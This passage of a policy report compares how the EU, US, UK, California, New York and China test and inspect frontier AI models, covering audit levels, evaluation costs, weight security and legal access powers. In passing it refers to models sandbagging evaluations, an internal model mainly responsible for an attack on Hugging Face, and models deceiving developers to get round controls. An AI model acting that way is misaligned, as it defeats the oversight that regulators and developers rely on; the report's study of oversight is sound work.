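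The European Union's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, just before it gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to its AI Office to monitor companies. The two groups may be largely the same people, because a New York Times article put the AI safety unit at about 40 in late September (summarised by Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030 (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*).

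Apollo Research's team at OpenAI has six people. If the EU placed a team of that size in each of six companies, it would need all 36 of the staff it had in July, leaving nobody in Brussels to run tests or read reports.

Higher pay would help with recruitment. IFP's estimates assume a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale, but IFP says senior researchers would need more. A regulator can also hire outside assessors, but many depend on developers for access, and the regulator still needs staff who can judge the assessors' work. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX shows that delegation can fail badly when the agency lacks that expertise.

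### How much assurance to ask for

Regulators with limited staff could ask for different amounts of evidence from different developers. Brundage and colleagues set out what an auditor would need at each of their four levels. The dates in the table are forecasts made in January 2026, and the last two depended on large investments starting soon after.

| Level | Length of audit | Access | What it could detect | Ready |
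|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with raw reasoning, output probabilities and filters that can be switched off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access with all safeguards removable; samples of training logs; computing records; interviews with staff | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Early to mid-2026 |
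| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs that the company has not disclosed | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 |

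An audit at the first level relies heavily on what the company says about itself. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they could still miss a secret training run. Even the third level would not satisfy someone who believed the company would take any opportunity to deceive its auditors.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. General white-box access starts only at the third level, although auditors at the second may use some internal access to look for sandbagging. The second level improves on the first mostly by giving auditors more time, more documents and conversations with staff. METR's reviews of Anthropic support putting these before general white-box access, since reading a private report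 was enough to change some of METR's conclusions.

Several employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organisations would get more work under this scheme. The levels are still useful because they require an auditor to state what the audit could not have found. A regulator could also use them to budget. For example, if a second-level audit took four people three months, the labour would cost about $350,000 at IFP's rate.

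### Why tests need constant replacement

Behavioural tests become too easy as models improve. The tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR now warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable even with its newer set of tasks. When a model passes every task, the regulator knows it has the ability being tested but can't tell how much further that ability extends.

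Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because human experts have to attempt them too, for comparison. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research problems, used 71 attempts by human experts, with up to eight hours for each. If a new set had 100 tasks that each took an expert 40 hours, and three experts tried each one, the human attempts alone would take 12,000 hours of skilled work.

Testers have found ways to run fewer tasks. For benchmarks made of simple questions, a hundredth of the computing or less can produce nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the reduction is only a factor of two to three and a half. *EarlyEval* (2026) also proposes predicting, before an agent has finished a task, whether it will succeed. These shortcuts help in comparing models, but a regulator looking for a rare fault may need the runs they leave out.

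Simple mistakes in the design of a test can also waste expensive computing. In the original version of one airline customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

If a test's questions leak, a model may do well because it has seen the answers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had to remove one agent set-up in December 2025 after finding evidence of leaked data in its logs. METR keeps some tasks private and, when it tests openly available models, uses only hosting companies that promise to retain no data. This protects the questions as long as the companies keep that promise. When a developer hosts its own model, the questions have to pass through the servers of the company under test, so a regulator should use some questions only once and pay for replacements.

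Repeating tests after each update adds further expense. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than computing. With ten updates a year, computing at $36,000 per update would cost about as much as one technical employee. But if every update needed METR's one to two weeks of work, a single team would spend 10 to 20 weeks a year on one model. The regulator could automate the routine tests and save its staff for updates that might add new abilities, though automated tests are poor at finding unexpected problems.

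### Keeping the weights secure

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers have good reason to be careful about inspections. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) considers how outsiders could inspect a model without putting its weights at risk. The threats it lists range from a password posted online by accident to spying by a foreign state. The table compares the paper's main proposals.

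| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the developer's premises | Keeps the weights on equipment the developer controls | Governments may see foreign inspectors as spies |
| Secure hardware | Runs the model and the test where neither side can see the other's secrets | In March 2025, nobody knew whether it could handle models with billions of weights |
| Computing on encrypted data | Lets an assessor analyse a model without seeing its weights | Far from ready for large language models |
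| Restricted remote queries | Allows only approved analyses | May exclude the analysis an assessor turns out to need |
| Random noise added to results | Hides details about individual training examples | Can obscure a small but important effect |
| Confidentiality contracts and training | Deters leaks and reduces mistakes | Cannot undo a leak |

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site inspection but called it unfeasible for the time being, because no international body could make states accept foreign inspectors. They suggested voluntary visits in the meantime, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since arranged some. Most of the assessors are from the company's own country or a close ally, so the visits have not tested whether states would accept inspectors from other countries.

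The alternative is remote inspection, in which the assessor sends an analysis to the developer's computers and receives only the result. Limiting how much data can leave the system gives some protection. If a model has a trillion weights that take up two terabytes, and the system releases no more than 100 megabytes a day, copying the weights out would take about 55 years.

The same limit would restrict the inspector. If the model has 100 layers, each with 10,000 activations, recording them all takes about two megabytes per token, so the daily allowance would cover only about 50 tokens. The inspector would have to run probes and other tools inside the secure system and take away a summary. A limit on data also does little to protect a secret that fits in one sentence, such as a new training method.

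Tlaie and Farrell cite existing projects, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, as evidence that the technology for deeper remote examination is available. Published results from a trial on a frontier developer's own model are much harder to find. Before relying on such a system, a regulator should ask for a trial on a full-sized model with planted faults, to see whether remote inspectors find as many faults as inspectors with direct access to the weights.

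### Trade secrets and unreliable tools

For the most sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues suggest a practice used in other industries, where a few members of the audit team read the material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement and the others rely on their conclusions. The developer then has to trust fewer people, but the rest of the team can't check whether their colleagues interpreted the evidence correctly. An AI system could instead summarise the material for the whole team, although the AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack missed some of the tampering.

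Confidentiality can also conceal misconduct. Tlaie and Farrell recommend clear penalties for leaks, but say that such rules should not weaken protection for whistleblowers. A regulator could write this protection into the contract by allowing assessors to report suspected illegal conduct directly to the regulator.

Inspection tools can give wrong results, and security measures cannot make up for this. Until the tools are more reliable, a regulator has to budget for testing them on deliberately planted faults, and for further tests whenever an internal reading suggests a problem.

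### Limits in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict a government's right to demand source code from foreign companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, bars each country from requiring access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for selling software owned by someone from another member country. A regulator may still demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or examination if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure.

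A Canadian regulator could ask an American developer for code after a serious incident, but it would have a much weaker case for requiring every American developer to hand over code before selling a model in Canada.

Trade agreements differ in how they limit government demands for source code. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, signed in 2018, restricts demands for the code of mass-market software but not of software used in critical infrastructure. It lets governments require changes to code that breaks their laws, but has no equally explicit exception for inspections by regulators. The 2020 agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect people's safety online.

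These provisions were written for conventional software and do not mention model weights. A regulator could argue that weights are not source code, because training produces them and no programmer can read them as instructions. A developer might reply that the weights and the code together express a protected algorithm. How this dispute is resolved could decide whether a government may require white-box access as a routine condition of sale.

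The restrictions protect only foreign owners, so they matter less in the United States, where several leading developers are based. In 2023 the US government withdrew its support for a similar rule in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that it wanted room to regulate technology companies. Elsewhere, a regulator can reduce the legal risk by relying on behavioural tests for routine approvals and demanding code only in specific cases, giving written reasons and keeping the code strictly confidential.

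## What the law lets regulators test and inspect

Under the European Union's AI Act, an authority must try tests and documents before it can see the source code of AI used in sensitive tasks such as hiring. For the large models behind chatbots, the Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand the weights without running tests first. China requires developers to test a chatbot before they offer it to the public. The US federal government and the United Kingdom test new models only if developers agree.

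### High-risk systems: source code as a last resort

The Act treats an AI system as "high-risk" if it is intended for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or border control, or if it performs a safety function in certain regulated products. The provider must meet requirements including data quality, accuracy and human oversight. National market surveillance authorities check systems that are already on sale.

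Under *Article 74*, which the European Commission publishes online, these authorities can get full access to a provider's documentation and to its training and test data, as far as their work requires. They can get source code only if they give reasons, show that they need it to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and have exhausted testing and checks of the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

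Suppose an authority suspects that a hiring tool marks down applicants with career gaps. It can send the tool pairs of applications that differ only in the gap and compare the scores. A consistent difference would probably settle the question, and the authority would then have little ground to ask for the code. If the results were contradictory, it could argue that testing had proved insufficient, even if it had not run every possible test.

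The rule fits machine learning badly because Article 74 does not mention weights. The article does preserve the authorities' powers under a 2019 regulation on product checks, including access to embedded software when they need it to assess compliance. An authority could argue that this covers weights, but a provider could reply that this reading would make the limits on source code pointless.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* applies when a notified body, an organisation authorised to certify products, examines a system before sale. The notified body reads the documentation and can ask for more tests or run its own. It can also visit the premises where the provider develops and tests the system. It can examine the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient.

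Few systems will go through this procedure. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems, so a tool can go on sale before any outsider has tested it.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal would have given both authorities and notified bodies the source code whenever they needed it to assess compliance and gave their reasons. Negotiators later added the requirement to try everything else first.

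*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept these limits but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Before the hiring requirements start, an authority can't use the source-code power to check whether a hiring tool meets them. Most tools already on sale when the requirements start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

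The amendments also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on large models. It now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order the company to explain its system. If a company refuses, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

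These inspections can't cover a developer's headquarters in San Francisco. The new powers probably don't let the Office bypass the limits on source code either, because the amending regulation's preamble says the Office may not use a general power to avoid the conditions attached to a specific one.

### General-purpose models: any access an employee has

A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

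The European Commission can start with process evidence. Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows it to request the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself to check the provider's compliance, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office does not have to request documents before investigating a systemic risk. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need the Board's approval.

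The Act lets the Commission request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific, listing access to the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is in use. Under the regulation, this access may include every level the provider gives its own employees. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

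Permission to modify the system's state would probably cover experiments such as removing o3's reasoning about tests or suppressing patterns in a model's activations. The regulation does not mention training a copy of the model, which was the most effective method in the sandbagging game. An inspector with the weights could still train a copy, but each request must specify the means and conditions of access, so the Commission would be wise to name training in the request.

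The Commission can also set minimum speeds for the connection. An evaluator with 30 days to complete 30,000 agent runs, for example, has to finish 1,000 a day, and a developer could prevent this by slowing the connection. The regulation forbids providers from imposing constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

The provider may have to turn off any logging that tracks the Commission's work, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Logs could reveal the test questions to the provider, but they also help it notice when someone is copying the model's weights, so turning them all off would create a security risk. The Commission could let the provider log who connected and how much data left the system, but not the prompts and answers.

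### Safeguards for developers

A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the possible fines. If the Commission intends to fine a company, it must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The company receives the documents cited in those findings, with other parties' secrets removed. It can also name outside lawyers and technical experts to read nearly the whole file unredacted, but these advisers may not share the confidential parts with the company.

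These rules mainly protect a company against an unfair fine. A leak of the weights could do more harm, but the implementing regulation covers that risk in less detail. The Commission must check an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert, who must keep the material confidential. But the regulation doesn't require evaluators to work on the developer's servers instead of taking a copy of the weights.

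The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers, which could count against them. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission may have to choose between experts who know these companies well and those who are clearly independent of them. A developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

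### What the Commission can do with the evidence

If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider just for refusing access, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

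The implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. The Commission could therefore block a release based on documents alone if they showed that a developer had skipped a required risk assessment. Evidence that a model was dangerous would not be enough without a sign of a breach, though releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would probably be a breach.

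### Why the two sets of rules differ

The number of companies and regulators involved could explain why the EU made inspection a last resort for high-risk systems but much easier for general-purpose models. Thousands of companies may sell high-risk systems, and authorities in 27 countries will enforce the rules. If all those authorities could routinely demand source code, there would be many more opportunities for leaks. Only a few dozen companies make large general-purpose models, and the Commission alone supervises them.

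A hiring tool has a defined task, so an authority can usually test whether it treats similar applicants alike. A general-purpose model might cause a disaster through a fault too rare to appear in any practical number of tests, which gives the regulator a stronger reason to seek evidence other than test results.

The timing of the rules may matter too. Lawmakers drafted the source-code provision with conventional software in mind and added most of the rules on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission wrote the details on access in 2026, when much more research existed on which kinds of access are useful.

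The experimental evidence supports the limits on inspecting high-risk systems fairly well, because carefully chosen tests can reveal most of what an authority needs to know about a narrow tool. It also supports giving regulators broad access to general-purpose models, though more for reading logs and for training copies of the models than for interpreting activations.

Article 92 may not cover models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a developer could argue that this exclusion applies to its internal models.

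### The Code of Practice

Article 92 covers evaluations by the Commission. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed terms for evaluations that developers arrange themselves. Developers can sign the code to show how they comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed it in 2025, but Meta refused.

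A developer that signs the code must give its own evaluation teams adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, raw output scores, written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get enough time and relevant information about the model and its training data. The code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks, much longer than outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

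Independent outside evaluators should also get adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed. The second exception could matter because few organisations do this work.

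The code therefore brings some white-box access into ordinary pre-release testing, which the Act itself does not require. But it lets the developer make the first decision about what is "adequate" or "appropriate". A developer could give outside testers only a chat window and the model's written reasoning, and argue that the testers needed nothing more. The AI Office could disagree, but perhaps only after the model had been released.

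*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes another kind of discretion. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task but declined. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but it can make results hard to compare. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 57% if the tester leaves them out and 40% if they count as failures.

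Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's development where developers make such choices, and require developers to explain each choice. This would make safety reports easier to compare at little cost. It would not show which choice was right, so for refusals the Office would do better to insist on testing a version of the model that does not refuse.

### First uses of the Commission's powers

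The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in dealings with the Office, so he has seen the process from their side. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

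Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that requests for information had gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026). She also said that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing took skilled people and enough time. It is unclear whether the Commission has also demanded access to a model under Article 92.

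The Commission can inspect a model whose weights are public without using Article 92. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems. The centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing some Chinese open-weight models. An official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the centre's tests, so the results may not answer the questions the AI Office needs answered. The tests could still give EU staff practice in white-box methods before they try those methods on a closed model.

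### Proposals to put public inspectors inside companies

In October 2026 Hungary published a discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, the team would join a developer's work while the developer was still building and testing a model, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, arguing that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

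The Commission can already demand the same access to a model as the developer's employees have, but only for a particular evaluation. The Hungarian plan would add a continuing presence and cover models before they go on the market. That would help with incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. The plan would also give assessors the power to stop something, which METR lacks at Anthropic.

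The proposal would be hard to carry out. The EU would need many more people than the 36 now in its evaluation unit to place teams in several companies at once. It would probably also have to amend the Act, since the current rules largely exclude research before release. Most of the companies are American, and the US government might object to foreign officials inside their laboratories. The EU could bar companies that refused to admit a team from selling their models in Europe, but that would also hurt European customers.

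In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for compulsory tests of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call does not go as far as Hungary, and it does not by itself give any regulator new powers.

### The United States: voluntary federal testing

No general law allows the federal government to demand a model for testing. The scheme President Trump ordered in June 2026 offers up to 30 days of early access, but only if developers consent.

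Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) reported that European and British officials were adjusting how they test models as the deadline for the American framework approached. The people behind the European and British approaches said that any American framework would be only a start. The American administration finalised its framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which abilities would bring a model into the scheme, whether testers would see anything beyond the model's outputs, or what result would lead the government to ask for a delay.

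A voluntary scheme can still pressure a developer. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, although no published rule required it to. Such a request can work faster than a formal order, but the company has no written findings to challenge, and the public can't judge whether the evidence justified the delay. In Europe, the Commission would have to give reasons when requesting access, and would have to show initial evidence of a breach before ordering a company to delay a release.

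CAISI, which does much of the government's testing, belongs to the Commerce Department and relies on agreements with developers. When the department renamed the centre in June 2025, it asked CAISI to test models for national security risks and to help protect American technology from "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments. These tasks could conflict. If CAISI found a serious fault in an American model, a foreign regulator might use the finding to restrict the model.

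CAISI also lacks the independence that would protect it from political pressure. Its leaders answer to the commerce secretary, who serves at the president's pleasure, and it has reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Its tests may be technically excellent, but other regulators and the public can't rely on results they never see, and they can't tell whether CAISI would publish a finding that embarrassed the administration.

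Virkkunen told Axios that the United States and Europe often end up addressing the same safety concerns (*EU tech chief*, 2026). However, an American developer can legally decline a federal test, while a developer that refuses access under Article 92 can be fined.

### California and New York: binding rules on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

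The law does not require a company to use outside evaluators, and it does not allow the state to test a model or inspect its weights. Almost all the evidence it produces is about companies' processes. A company that breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 covers models that developers use internally, which the EU's evaluation power may miss. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models, normally every three months. The state has to rely on the company's own account, but it learns that a powerful internal model exists and what the company thinks could go wrong.

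Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face had to be reported.

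Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as trade secrecy and security allow. METR similarly lists the evidence it could not discuss.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to bring it closer to California's law and is now similar in most respects. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, it does not give the state routine access to models.

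Both laws face political opposition in Washington. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the two laws were struck down, there would be no federal equivalent, because the federal scheme is voluntary.

### The United Kingdom: expertise without powers

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, so its access depends on what each developer offers. It is a research body rather than a regulator, so it can't demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release. Its staff have designed some of the most demanding tests of auditing methods, including the sandbagging game.

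Martino Lena notes that in 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive promised access for embedded assessors. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but it was free to choose which outsiders could examine its model and when. That is a serious weakness in a voluntary system, because a government can lose access to the model it most wants to test.

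Voluntary access also has benefits. A developer may share more with researchers who can't fine it, and the institute can negotiate access to new kinds of evidence without waiting for the law to change. The institute's larger staff can also do more testing than the EU's unit, though the EU's unit has far greater legal powers. The UK could keep these benefits by leaving routine research voluntary and giving ministers a reserve power to require access when a developer refuses.

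### China: tests and filings before public release

Since August 2023, China has required security assessments for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice covers most public chatbots. Providers file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, through its provincial offices. The filing includes the assessment report, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

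The national standard for these assessments relies heavily on behavioural tests. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and invasions of privacy. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The limits on refusals that Hadfield and Clark describe come from the same rules.

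A model could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Even if the provider had to correct every unacceptable answer, a random sample of 1,000 questions would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects 1 input in 10,000. Regulators can use the test to enforce ordinary limits on content, including political censorship, but it is poor evidence about rare disasters.

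The standard also requires staff to read a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% of the sample must be acceptable.

Officials can also inspect a service after release. Providers must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms on request, and give officials necessary technical help. The 2023 rules do not mention weights, but a Chinese company would find it difficult to refuse a regulator that asked for them. The rules don't apply to research or to internal use that isn't offered to the public in China, which leaves a gap similar to the one in Article 92.

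### How the regimes compare

The table compares what each regime allows and whether anyone has used it.

| Regime | Behavioural tests | Internal inspection | Process evidence | Binding or voluntary | Used yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Authorities and notified bodies can run their own | Source code or the trained model, as a last resort | Documentation and training data | Binding | Not yet; the requirements start in December 2027 |
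| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission can run its own | Weights, hosting infrastructure and anything employees can access | Documents and other information needed to assess compliance | Binding | Information requests since August 2026; use of Article 92 unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | By the developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Activations and gradients where appropriate | Information about the model and its training data | Voluntary to sign | Yes, by developers that signed |
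| US federal scheme | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Terms not public by mid-October | Terms not public by mid-October | Voluntary | Unclear for the new framework; earlier agreements have led to tests |
| California, SB 53 | The developer summarises its own | None | Safety framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Binding | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer describes its own | None | Safety framework and incident reports | Binding | Not yet; it starts in January 2027 |
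| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Voluntary | Yes, but not for Mythos 5.1 before its release |
| China, public generative AI services | Required before release | Weights not mentioned; providers must explain algorithms and give technical help | Assessment report, labelling rules and checks of training data | Binding | Yes; 302 services had filed by the end of 2024 |
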